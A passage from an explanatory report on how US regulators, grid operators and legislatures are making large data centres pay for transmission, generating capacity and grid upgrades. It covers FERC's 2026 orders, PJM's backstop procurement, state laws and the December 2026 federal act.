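On the same day, FERC issued separate orders on ordinary data centres, which have no power plant on their side of the connection. It sent one to each of the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, which CSIS's *Large Load Reform* says serve nearly two-thirds of American electricity demand. Utilities elsewhere, including those in much of the Southeast, don't have to respond, although FERC encouraged them to propose similar changes.

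Under the Federal Power Act, FERC must find an existing rate unjust or unreasonable before it can impose a new one. In its June orders, FERC made this finding only provisionally. It gave the operators 60 days to defend their rules or propose changes, and let them request up to 90 more. FERC suggested treating new customers of at least 50 MW on lines above 69 kilovolts as a separate category, with clearer studies that take no more than 60 to 90 days.

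Two of the proposed changes in FERC's order to PJM concern who pays. Under one, PJM would publish a searchable list of the local upgrades that large loads require, with their estimated costs. At a meeting of state and federal regulators, the chair of Iowa's commission said that a state can't charge a cost to the customer who caused it if it doesn't know what caused it. The list would help states identify the cause, but FERC limited it to local projects because regional planning already has stricter disclosure rules.

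The other change is a standard cost recovery agreement between PJM, the transmission owner and the transmission customer, which is usually the data centre's electricity supplier. The customer would promise a minimum contribution to the transmission revenue requirement, based on the megawatts it requested, and provide financial security for it. The customer would owe this money if the data centre opened late, used less power than planned or never opened. The transmission owner would then credit the payment against the revenue requirement, which would benefit everyone in the zone, including the cooperative in the earlier example.

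Suppose the agreement sets the minimum at $30.4 million a year, the amount the 500 MW site would pay at full power. If the site draws only 100 MW, its supplier pays $6.3 million in ordinary charges and another $24.1 million under the agreement. Existing customers' extra cost falls from $31.7 million to $7.6 million, which is the subsidy they would have paid even if the data centre had opened as planned.

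FERC could remove that subsidy by setting a higher minimum. It writes that contributions should be "commensurate with the costs incurred", which could mean the full $38 million. But it also says it doesn't intend to change how regions now divide the cost of upgrades, and it describes the agreement mainly as protection against demand that fails to appear. It asked for further comments on the design.

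Several utilities already have agreements like this with data centres, and the terms can be controversial. In August 2026 Utility Dive reported that Microsoft was disputing agreements in Wisconsin that it said failed to protect ratepayers. In Illinois, the developer PowerHouse Hillwood accused the utility ComEd of using its monopoly power to stop a data centre. A standard agreement would make it harder for a utility to favour one developer over another or to demand more security than it needs.

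### Objections from consumer advocates and FirstEnergy

In July 2026 consumer advocates from five states told FERC that its order to PJM fails to address how to allocate the cost of network upgrades, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. The example supports them, since existing customers would still pay $7.6 million a year even with a guarantee of the ordinary charge. The orders mostly leave the existing allocation in place for PJM's customers, although FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, promised "a future of fair cost allocation" in a statement accompanying them.

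A few weeks earlier, the utility FirstEnergy had proposed the more direct solution of having FERC make data centres pay for their transmission interconnection, using a method from the gas pipeline industry, according to Howland (2026), *FirstEnergy asks FERC to require data centers to pay for transmission interconnection costs*.

FERC's usual policy for pipelines is that existing customers should not subsidise an expansion. If the expansion costs more than the average of the existing system, the new customers pay a separate, higher rate. If it costs less, FERC can include the cost in the general rate so that everyone benefits. Under this policy, the data centre in the example would pay $38 million for the $400 million upgrade, and existing customers would lose nothing. The cost of the $200 million upgrade would go into the general rate, and existing customers would save $10.5 million.

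This rule is attractive because existing customers can gain from growth without having to pay for it. It is harder to apply to a power grid than to a pipeline. A pipeline company can usually tell which customers need a new section of pipe, whereas electricity spreads over every available path and one upgrade can solve several problems at once. The rule would work well for upgrades that the studies link to one large site. For a regional line that serves 20 data centres and also replaces an old line, FERC would still have to estimate who benefits.

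### Federal and state authority

FERC claims exclusive authority over the terms on which large loads, or the utilities acting for them, use the interstate network, and over the studies that identify which upgrades that use requires. It reasons that the studies determine what the transmission owner builds, and that the cost of building it goes into rates that only FERC may regulate. The Supreme Court has accepted federal authority over practices that directly affect wholesale rates, and in 2002 it upheld FERC's authority over transmission that retail customers buy separately from their power.

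FERC says it will prevent cost shifting among transmission customers. It says it will leave cost shifting among retail customers for the states to prevent, since they still control retail sales and siting. A data centre may sign an agreement that guarantees payments towards the transmission revenue requirement. FERC wants to review such agreements even if state law requires them, but says its review doesn't override state tariffs.

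Much of the opposition has been to a broader proposal, the Secretary of Energy's October 2025 request that FERC consider standard federal rules for connecting large loads. New Project Media's *State regulators fire initial salvos against FERC rulemaking over large-load interconnection* describes objections from regulators in Georgia, Arkansas and North Carolina, who feared that such rules would upset state authority and existing procedures. The state commissioners' association also opposed federal jurisdiction over these connections, and the large technology companies largely agreed, according to Latitude Media's *What’s in FERC’s large load interconnection docket*. Meta argued that a detailed national standard could slow connections down.

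The June orders are narrower than that proposal. FERC left local utilities in charge of the studies they already carry out and said it didn't need to settle who has authority over every other part of the connection process. Its claim to authority over transmission rates is strong, since Congress gave it that job in 1935. It is harder to decide how far "directly affect" extends. A data centre's location also affects transmission costs, but that can't be enough to put FERC in charge of local zoning.

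FERC has since recognised limits on federal authority. In October 2026 it rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large loads that lack matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

### The grid operators' November filings

Five grid operators filed proposed changes to their large-load rules in November (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study new power plants and large loads together, which it expects to take one year instead of two. Other operators focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own capacity, and cost transparency (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

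PJM would also require stronger evidence and more money from developers earlier, which should remove some speculative projects before anyone builds upgrades for them. It would tell states the cost of the upgrades that data centres cause, which PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) describes as "empowering states to bill Large Loads for those costs". This could help Virginia charge its own data centres. It would help Maryland much less, because Maryland could see what Virginia's data centres cost its households but could not bill them.

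Large corporate buyers of electricity object to the proposal for a different reason. Writing for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that PJM's combined process would delay both new power plants and new customers. If so, the region's capacity shortage could last longer, and households might lose more through higher capacity prices than they gain from better information about transmission.

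PJM has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. Until FERC approves a change, PJM's existing rules for dividing the cost of upgrades remain in force. Even after a change, some data centres will probably keep their present terms, because FERC has told the operators to minimise disruption to existing agreements and allow time to finish agreements that are nearly complete.

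## Requiring data centres to bring power or accept cuts

A shortage of power plants raises the price of capacity for everyone, and better rules for sharing the cost of wires do not fix it. A new customer can avoid adding to the shortage by supplying as much power as it needs, or by ceasing to draw power from the grid when supply runs short.

In the earlier capacity auction example, data centres added 2,250 megawatts (MW) to a requirement of 150,000 MW, and the price rose from $250 to $400 per MW-day. If they had brought about 2,280 MW of new plants, supply would have stayed at 101.5% of the requirement and the price at $250. The price would also have stayed at $250 if they had agreed to switch off in a shortage, because PJM would not have had to buy capacity for them. In both cases, existing customers would have avoided paying about an extra $8 billion a year.

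### New plants and existing ones

A contract with an existing plant does not have this effect. If the data centres in the example had bought the output of 2,250 MW of plants already in the auction, demand would still have grown without any increase in supply. The contract would have protected the data centres, but nobody else, from the higher price.

Google made both kinds of deal with the nuclear company Constellation in October 2026. Gayed (2026), in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investment newsletter, reports that Google will buy 890 MW of new output from upgrades to 11 reactors for 20 years, and 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants for 15 years. If Google used all 3,590 MW for new data centres, other plants would have to replace the 2,700 MW taken from existing supply.

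A contract can keep open an old plant that would otherwise have closed, which helps as much as building a new one. But a new plant may add nothing to total supply if its developer takes a turbine or a place in the connection queue that another project would have used.

How capacity is measured also affects whether a data centre's new supply covers its demand. In July 2026 PJM proposed that the supply should cover the demand in installed capacity, roughly a plant's full rated output. A 100 MW data centre could meet that test with a 100 MW battery. But PJM credited an eight-hour battery with only 70% of its rating in a recent auction, and 100 MW of extra peak demand adds about 93 MW to the accredited capacity the region needs. The data centre would pass the test and still leave PJM about 23 MW shorter of accredited capacity than before.

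### How PJM came to its July plan

PJM's market monitor has long wanted large data centres to bring their own generation. In 2025 it proposed that they wait in a queue until there was enough capacity and transmission to serve them, and in November it filed a complaint asking FERC to confirm that PJM could refuse to connect them until then. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*, PJM's board had meanwhile chosen a milder package that would give new power plants a faster route to connection and require large loads to bring capacity or accept cuts when PJM asked.

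The board announced this on 16 January 2026. The same day, the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of PJM's 13 states published a joint statement of principles, which PJM (2026) lists among the reasons for its later proposals. They wanted PJM to offer new plants 15 years of guaranteed income and to charge the cost to data centres that had neither brought their own supply nor agreed to cuts.

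The faster route for power plants came first, in June, when FERC (2026) accepted a special track for up to ten large projects a year. The other two parts, a one-time purchase of new capacity and a service that would cut power to large loads, took until July. PJM's members had voted by more than two-thirds for a different, voluntary version of the purchase. PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) rejected it because buyers might not sign up for enough capacity to close the gap.

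### How the purchase would work

PJM calls the purchase the Reliability Backstop Procurement. Its initial target was 6,831 MW, the shortfall in the July capacity auction. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* sets out the design:

- Only new supply can take part. It must not already have a commitment from an earlier auction, and it must be running by June 2032. New agreements to reduce demand also count.
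- PJM selects the offers that can start earliest, and then the cheapest. The average price of everything it selects cannot exceed $555 per MW-day.
- Each plant receives the price it asked for until May 2043. A plant that opens in June 2028 gets 15 years, and one that opens in 2032 gets 11.
- A plant that opens late pays a charge of 20% of its price. After three years of delay it loses the commitment.

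The plants also sell their capacity in the ordinary auction, and the new contract pays them the difference between the auction price and the promised price. If a plant is due $555 and the auction pays $325, it receives another $230. If PJM bought the full 6,831 MW at $555, the top-up would cost about $570 million a year. It would rise to about $950 million if the auction price fell to $175, so customers bear the risk that a later glut will lower the auction price. In return, developers do not have to finance a plant on prices fixed for only one year.

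Closing the shortfall would reduce the risk of blackouts, but it might not lower the auction price. On PJM's standard demand curve, the price is 80% of the maximum when supply exactly meets the requirement. With a maximum of $555, that is about $444, which is above the $325 cap. Supply would have to exceed the requirement by about 1% before the price fell below the cap and households saw any reduction.

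### Getting the bill to the data centres

When a data centre buys its power at retail, PJM can charge only the load-serving entity that supplies it, not the data centre itself. In the July plan, PJM divides the cost among local areas according to each area's expected growth in demand. The local utility then tells PJM which suppliers are responsible, following any instructions from the state. If nobody identifies them, PJM spreads the cost over all the customers in the area.

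Suppose an area with a peak of 10,000 MW is responsible for 1,000 MW of the purchase, at a top-up of $230 per MW-day, or $84 million a year. If the state assigns that cost to 1,000 MW of new data centres, they pay about $84,000 per MW a year on top of the ordinary capacity price. If the state does nothing, a household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak pays about $25 a year towards plants that PJM bought for data centres.

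A state also has to make sure the data centre keeps paying. The area's share stays fixed for 15 years, even if the data centre closes after five, so a state would need minimum charges, exit fees and collateral like those in large-load tariffs. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that, for the same purpose, the Department of Energy asked for continuous tracking of whether projects open or are "delayed, reduced, or cancelled".

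### FERC's ruling and the amended plan

On 29 September FERC accepted the purchase but suspended it for five months. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, FERC ordered further written arguments on how to divide the cost, how much security suppliers must provide, and what a transmission owner owes if it leaves PJM. FERC did not object to the basic design or the $555 limit. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, reports that PJM had planned to start taking offers on 30 September and had to postpone.

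FERC encouraged PJM to file a new version instead of defending the old one, and PJM did so on 29 October. Under the new version, described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), PJM would divide the cost according to growth in large loads alone, so an area would pay nothing for growth that comes from new houses. PJM would measure large-load growth from the actual peak in summer 2026 to the forecast for 2028/29, and local utilities would have to report which of that growth is firm. PJM also lowered the security it requires from suppliers and removed an exemption for some municipal utilities and cooperatives.

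If FERC agrees, PJM will take offers from 1 to 28 March 2027, set the final target on 28 April and publish the results on 10 May. The new rule should be better at charging the right areas, but within each area the state still has to shift the cost to the data centres.

### Why the target may fall to 630 MW

PJM will recalculate the shortfall before it buys anything. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the shortfall could be as little as 630 MW because utilities have lowered their forecasts of large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

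A shortfall is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to the forecast. Each 100 MW of expected peak demand adds about 93 MW to the requirement. If lower forecasts explain the whole change, utilities have removed about 6,600 MW of expected demand. That is only about 4% of PJM's peak, but nearly three-quarters of the roughly 9,000 MW of unbuilt data centres estimated earlier to be behind the July auction. The cuts may be a little smaller, because PJM also subtracts new supply that companies have already contracted for.

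The amended plan gives utilities a reason to be careful about which projects they report. Before, if a utility reported a doubtful project, all of PJM's customers paid for the added requirement. Under the amended plan, the utility's own area could be left with a 15-year bill. PJM had also begun to examine projects more strictly. In December 2025 PJM executive Stu Bresler said this could significantly lower the next forecast, Utility Dive reported.

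Some utilities may now report too little future demand. If a utility leaves out a project because its contract is not quite final, the project may still open in 2028, and the region would then be short of the capacity PJM had decided not to buy. Customers pay for unnecessary plants for 15 years if the forecast is too high, but a forecast that is too low exposes them to high prices and a greater risk of blackouts until somebody builds more.

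The lower forecast might not have saved customers anything in the July auction. With a shortfall of only 630 MW, supply would have been about 99.5% of the requirement and the price on the standard curve about $490, so the $325 cap would still have set the price. The long-term outlook also remains tight, as PJM's board expects large loads to grow by about 70,000 MW by 2038, ten times the original target of this one-time purchase.

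### The curtailment plan that FERC rejected

The purchase would take years to produce new plants. In the meantime, PJM wanted to cut power to new large loads first in a shortage. From June 2027, its proposed Interim Resource Adequacy Service would have covered new customers of 50 MW or more that had not brought enough capacity, if PJM could not serve them and still meet its reliability standard. Local utilities would have told these customers to reduce their use before PJM turned to its paid emergency programmes. The customers could have received compensation for verified cuts, and each state would have decided who would pay for it.

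PJM also planned to leave new large loads out of the demand in its auctions from 2029/30 until they brought new supply. This would have dealt directly with the price effect the market monitor estimated, since PJM would no longer buy capacity for data centres that had not arranged any. But leaving them out is safe only if PJM can cut their power before other customers' in a shortage. Otherwise the auction price falls, the data centres draw power as usual, and every customer shares the shortage caused by buying too little capacity.

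On 9 October FERC rejected the curtailment service, along with the rules that would have let data centres avoid it by bringing capacity. It kept only the definition of a large load and a registry of such customers. Gayed quotes FERC's objection that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". States regulate retail service, so PJM cannot decide which retail customers lose power. Howland reports that FERC also thought the plan might be discriminatory. According to the more precise account in Troutman Energy Report, some provisions "had not been shown to be" just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination. PJM can therefore try again with better evidence, but that would not solve the problem of jurisdiction.

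SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) notes that the decision leaves the issue largely to the states. A 2025 Texas law already requires new sites of 75 MW or more to be able to shut down when the grid operator orders emergency cuts. In PJM, one state's rule would also protect its neighbours, because the states share the same reserve. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for others to act, and a strict state may lose data centres to a more lenient neighbour.

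### Interruptible service in the Southwest Power Pool

FERC does not object to interruptible service in principle. In June 2026 it accepted such a service from the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the central United States. Conditional High Impact Large Load Service lets a utility connect a large customer sooner if the customer accepts interruptions when the grid cannot serve everyone.

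This differs from PJM's plan mainly in being an optional transmission service, which a utility requests for its customer. PJM's plan would have placed new retail customers in the interruptible group unless they brought capacity. Federal authority over transmission is well established, and a customer who wants ordinary service can wait for it.

PJM already has to offer a similar arrangement to data centres beside power plants. One of the services FERC ordered for them is an interruptible one with no charge for generating capacity, because PJM does not have to plan for that demand, as JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains. The data centre saves money by accepting cuts, and other customers do not have to buy capacity for it. But because the service is optional, it protects those customers only if enough data centres choose it, and a developer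 who can get firm power at a capped price may see little reason to do so.

### Ireland's matching rule

Ireland faced the same problem earlier and on a larger scale relative to its grid. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office, and the grid operator had largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities set terms for new data centres to start connecting again.

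A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches its requested demand. This equipment must take part in the wholesale market, so it can also help other customers in a shortage. Data centres must also match at least 80% of their annual use with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland, and have several years to reach that level.

The Irish rule avoids PJM's main legal difficulty because one regulator oversees both the network and the retail market, and no neighbouring state can undercut it in the same way. It also applies before a customer connects, when the customer can still choose to build elsewhere. Its weakness is that capacity equal to a data centre's demand cannot always meet that demand. A four-hour battery is of little help in a week of cold, still weather, and a gas plant that can run all week increases the country's dependence on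 imported fuel. It is too early to know how many developers will accept the terms.

American utilities that own power plants can do something similar by keeping new plants separate from old ones. In November 2026, FERC approved contracts between an Indiana utility, NIPSCO, and a sister company formed to supply large loads while protecting the utility's other customers, according to Troutman Energy Report. In principle, this keeps the new plants' costs out of household rates.

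### How many hours of cuts

The case for flexibility is that demand peaks for only a few hours a year. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, estimated how much constant new demand 22 American grid areas could add without exceeding their past seasonal peaks, if the new customers cut back when necessary. The areas could add 76 gigawatts in total if those customers gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity, equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. At 0.5%, the areas could add 98 gigawatts, including 18 in PJM's territory.

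Most of the cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over more hours. At 0.25%, the new customers would have to reduce their use in about 85 hours a year, for around two hours at a time on average. The study does not model congested power lines, and it assumes that the grid can always meet its past peaks. The second assumption is doubtful in PJM, which is already short of its target reserve. Old plants are also closing, and a severe winter storm can strain the system for days. A data centre that can cut its use for only two hours at a time would be least useful during such a storm, when other customers most need the power.

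For many AI companies, accepting cuts of this length should be cheaper than paying for capacity. Suppose a data centre and its chips cost $40 million per MW and last five years. Each hour of lost computing then wastes about $913 of equipment per MW, so 22 hours wastes about $20,000. Capacity at the capped price of $325 per MW-day costs about $119,000 per MW a year, so accepting cuts saves money unless they add up to more than about 130 hours of full shutdown a year. This estimate leaves out profits on the lost work and any penalties owed to the data centre's customers, which could be much larger than the equipment cost. Cuts are also easier to accept for model training, which can usually be paused, than for services that must keep running, such as a hospital's records system.

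There is much less evidence that data centres will make such cuts. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) describes a trial in Phoenix in which software reduced the power use of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours while keeping delays within agreed limits. The trial shows that the software works, but 256 chips draw only a few hundred kilowatts, less than a thousandth of what a large campus needs. A 25% cut also removes only a quarter of the need for capacity, and many sites would have to meet the rest with their backup generators.

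Experience with other large customers gives some reason for optimism. PJM's auction for 2027/28 secured about 7.8 gigawatts of agreements to reduce demand, equal to about 4.7% of its forecast peak, according to FERC's *Docket No. ER26-455-000*. Only 3.4% of the region's demand response came from households or retail programmes. PJM can pay for these reductions because it checks that customers deliver them and penalises those who don't. A data centre that wants to avoid capacity charges should face at least the same checks and penalties, and should preferably have equipment that disconnects it automatically.

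### On-site gas and backup generators

Developers who bring their own power mostly choose gas. This removes their demand from the capacity market or meets it, but increases demand for gas. A 1,000 MW site running all year on an efficient gas plant burns about 0.16 billion cubic feet a day, a little under 0.2% of American gas consumption. With the smaller, less efficient turbines that developers can often get sooner, it burns about 0.22 billion cubic feet a day. One site hardly affects the national gas price, but forty sites with small turbines would burn the equivalent of nearly 10% of today's consumption, which could raise the cost of heating homes and running other gas plants across the country.

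Much of this gas use would happen anyway, since the grid would probably burn more gas to serve the same data centres. The additional harm comes mainly from the less efficient turbines and from duplicate equipment. A site with no grid connection needs its own spare generators for breakdowns, whereas thousands of customers on a shared grid can rely on the same reserve. Each spare turbine also leaves one fewer for utilities to buy while manufacturers' order books are full.

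Pollution from on-site plants is a technological externality, unlike their effect on the gas price, which is pecuniary. An on-site plant emits nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide just as a utility's does, often closer to homes. A rule that rewards data centres for bringing power, without charging for or limiting their pollution, could prevent a rise in electricity bills but make the air dirtier. Applying the same pollution rules to both kinds of plant would address this, provided the rules also cover the temporary turbines developers use while waiting for a permanent supply.

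Backup generators pose a similar problem over fewer hours. Most burn diesel, and federal air rules limit how long they can run outside an emergency. On 1 September 2026, an emergency order from the Department of Energy let PJM direct backup generators to run as a last resort before or during the most serious level of grid emergency, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). A few hours of diesel fumes may well be better than a blackout, but the trade-off would look much worse if data centres ran diesel generators for all 85 hours in the Duke estimate, on the hot afternoons when the air is often already bad. Batteries would avoid the local pollution until their charge ran out.

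### Old customers and new ones

PJM's plan treated two identical data centres differently if one was already in its forecast and the other arrived later. American utility law allows different treatment only when customers differ in a relevant way. The date of arrival is a weak reason by itself, because every megawatt puts the same strain on the system during a shortage, so switching off an old data centre helps as much as switching off a new one.

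Better reasons concern what customers can do and what they were promised. A new data centre can plan for interruptions by installing batteries or choosing work that can wait. The owners of an existing factory invested on the understanding that it would get firm service, and cutting it off first would cause them losses they had no chance to avoid. A large site is also easier to control than the 40,000 homes that use as much power. These differences could justify a rule for new large loads, at least during a shortage, but PJM would have to support them with evidence. They are a much weaker justification for letting a data centre that opens a few months before the deadline keep firm service permanently.

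The cost of new supply is a more solid basis. A state could apply FERC's pipeline policy to power plants by offering every new large customer a choice between firm service at the full cost of new capacity and cheaper, interruptible service. Existing large customers could have the interruptible option too. The state would then price two services instead of ranking customers by when they connected, and each data centre's choice would show how much it values uninterrupted power.

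## Taxes, laws and company pledges

Pricing firm and interruptible power separately requires a regulator that can calculate the cost of each. A legislature might prefer a tax, the remedy Pigou proposed for ordinary externalities. If the tax equals the cost that each extra kilowatt-hour imposes on other people, a data centre will use power only for work worth at least that much.

### What a levy would have to measure

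In the earlier example of rates set at average cost, a data centre paid 7 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) for power that cost 9 cents to supply. A levy of 2 cents per kWh would correct that exactly, but it would be the wrong amount almost anywhere else. The 500-megawatt (MW) site in the transmission example uses 4.38 terawatt-hours a year at full power. Where it needs a $400 million upgrade, it costs existing customers $7.6 million a year, or 0.17 cents per kWh. It saves them $10.5 million a year, or 0.24 cents per kWh, where the upgrade costs $200 million. The right tax at the cheaper location is therefore negative, and a uniform levy would give developers no reason to prefer that location.

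When a data centre uses power matters as much as where. Suppose other customers have to pay for the capacity it needs at the peak, which costs about $119,000 per MW a year at PJM's capped price. A levy that recovered this sum evenly over the year would be about 1.4 cents per kWh and would give the site little reason to cut back in any particular hour. If the levy applied only in the 85 or so hours of cuts estimated in the Duke University study, it would be about $1.40 per kWh, or $1,400 per MWh. That is more than the $913 per MW of equipment value wasted in an hour of lost computing, so many sites would probably cut back. But legislators can't specify those hours in advance, so the levy would have to follow the wholesale price or a warning from the grid operator.

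It is hardest to set a levy for the effect on market prices. For a 100 MW site in PJM's territory, three reasonable methods give very different answers:

- While the auction price stays at its cap, one more site doesn't change it, so the site owes nothing.
- If data centres make up a tenth of PJM's load, they added about $4.7 billion to other customers' costs in the July 2026 auction. An equal share of that is about $34 million a year.
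- On the steep part of the demand curve in the earlier auction example, the site raises other customers' costs by roughly $350 million a year.

Most of this effect is a transfer to power plant owners, so a corrective tax should leave it out. The size of a tax to fund household rebates would depend on what people think is fair, not on a measurement of waste.

The money also has to reach the people who bear the cost. A tax in Virginia brings nothing to households in Maryland that pay the same capacity price. Even within one state, a tax that goes into the general budget lowers electricity bills only if the legislature spends it that way. A utility can subtract what it charges a data centre from what it collects from other customers, which is a practical reason to use electricity rates instead of taxes.

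### Levies and tax exemptions

In 2025 Minnesota introduced a charge fairly close to a levy. Very large data centres pay an annual fee of $2 million to $5 million, depending on their peak demand, to fund energy-saving work in low-income homes. For a 100 MW site that uses 0.745 terawatt-hours a year, $2 million is about 0.27 cents per kWh. The fee doesn't depend on what the site costs other customers, so it resembles the hardship-fund contribution in Pennsylvania's model tariff more than Pigou's tax.

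In the same year, Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman proposed the Clean Cloud Act, which is closer to the textbook remedy. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would charge data centres for carbon emissions from their electricity above a regional limit, starting at $20 a ton. Those emissions are a technological externality, but a factory using the same electricity would not pay the charge.

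Most state tax policy favours data centres. Dozens of states exempt their equipment from sales tax to attract developers. Virginia's legislative audit commission calculated that the state's exemption saved companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

A state that exempts servers from sales tax can easily give up more money than it collects from a levy on electricity. If a data centre buys $30 million of equipment per MW and replaces it every five years, a 6% sales tax would cost it $360,000 per MW a year. At full power, that is about 4.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour it uses, twice the underpayment in the average-cost example.

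*Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026), a Vanderbilt University publication, recommends that states make such tax breaks transparent and offer them only with proof of a net economic benefit. That benefit is hard to prove because it depends largely on where the developer would otherwise have built. A state in PJM's territory that ends its exemption may lose the data centre and its local tax revenue to a neighbour, yet still pay the higher capacity price. An agreement among the states would avoid this, but each state would be tempted to break it.

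### Oregon, Texas and Florida

Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 covers data centres and cryptocurrency sites that use more than 20 MW. It requires the state's utility commission to put them in a separate rate class and set their rates in proportion to the cost of serving them. They must also sign contracts of at least ten years, with a minimum payment based on their expected use. The law applies only to investor-owned utilities. This is a substantial gap because a member-owned cooperative supplies Amazon's large sites in the east of the state.

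Texas Senate Bill 6, also from 2025, mainly sets conditions for connecting to the grid. It covers new customers of 75 MW or more in any industry. A developer must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the land, disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas and provide financial security. It must also contribute to the utility's cost of connecting the site. The law doesn't require a separate rate class, which would be of limited use because most large customers in Texas buy power from competing suppliers.

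The Texas commission divided the work into several proceedings, on connection standards, demand forecasts, emergency cuts and transmission charges. Transmission charges matter most for household bills, and the law gives the commission until the end of 2026 to review how it shares transmission costs. Zhou and colleagues estimate that under a rule close to the existing one, data centres would pay less than a third of the cost of the grid reinforcement they cause. If the commission keeps such a rule, the law will protect households mainly from the cost of projects that never open.

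Florida's 2026 law is more general. It directs the state's commission to make large customers bear the full cost of serving them, but leaves the commission to set the prices and contract terms. Duke Energy Florida's request to postpone a separate rate is an early test. Oregon's law leaves less room for such a delay because it requires a separate class for large customers.

### The House bill

The US House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September 2026 (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*). The July committee text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (U.S. House, 2026), sets out a standard for new contracts with data centres that need at least 100 MW at one site or campus. The rates these data centres pay should recover "the full, incremental cost" of any power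 plant, transmission or distribution upgrade needed to serve them, even if they leave. They must also provide financial security or contributions before the utility builds anything.

This is stricter than ordinary cost allocation. In the earlier cost-of-service example, a 100 MW data centre added $60 million a year to the utility's costs and paid $52.8 million. About $5.7 million of the shortfall came from new capacity that cost more than the old, and the House standard would make the data centre pay it. The other $1.5 million came from fuel, which isn't an upgrade, so existing customers would still pay it. The standard would also have little effect on capacity prices in states like New Jersey, where households pay for power plants through the auction.

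The bill would add the standard to a list of standards in the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 that state commissions must consider but may reject. The Supreme Court upheld this approach in 1982. Under the July text, a commission would have one year to start considering the standard or set a hearing date, and two years to decide. A state would be exempt if it had already adopted a comparable standard, held a proceeding on one, or put one to a vote in its legislature, even if it had rejected that standard.

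Utilities in 36 states had proposed or adopted large-load tariffs by March 2026, so many commissions could probably claim that exemption. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way. The bill's Republican sponsor, Gabe Evans, presented the lack of a federal mandate as an advantage (Broadband Breakfast, *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands*). A uniform rate would suit neither Mississippi, where one company owns both the plants and the wires, nor Ohio, where their ownership is separate.

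Senate Democrats thought the bill was too weak. One of them, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, blocked quick passage the day after the House vote and proposed an alternative, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. On 30 September, a second attempt to take up the bill failed because it got 57 votes to 43 and needed 60, according to PolicyRisk. Congress then passed a different law.

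### The federal law of December 2026

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The act mostly concerns permits for energy projects, but it also directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). States can use the revenue to reduce other customers' rates, and utilities must report the electricity they sell to data centres separately.

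Heinrich's office says the law could make data centres pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under earlier policy. The figures come from a report by the consulting firm Grid Strategies. If the extra $3.5 billion a year were spread over all the electricity that other American customers use, it would save them about 0.09 cents per kWh, or $11 a year for a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month. The saving would be larger where data centres cluster, but paying for transmission does not reduce capacity prices.

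It is less clear how far the law covers the cost of power plants. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy*, a September fact sheet, says only that data centres will pay all their associated transmission costs. States have traditionally regulated the cost of a new gas plant in a utility's rate base.

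The new duty could still change a lot. A requirement that data centres cover the whole cost of network upgrades is hard to reconcile with FERC's position in June, which left the existing division of that cost in place. FERC must implement the law while also deciding on the grid operators' November filings. McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, describes the main question as how the commission will prioritise its new workload.

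The permitting rules may lower market prices more than the payment rules do, because they address delays in adding supply. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) reports that the law speeds up approval of power lines, solar farms and pipelines, and limits lawsuits against them. Faster permits won't shorten the wait for gas turbines, so power lines, batteries and solar farms should benefit first.

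Those same rules caused most of the opposition. Senator Jeff Merkley agreed that data centres should pay their share but voted against advancing the bill because it would encourage fossil fuels and weaken environmental protections (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). Tammy Baldwin, another opponent, also supports making data centres pay. The votes against the package are therefore poor evidence that senators oppose charging data centres.

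### What seven companies promised

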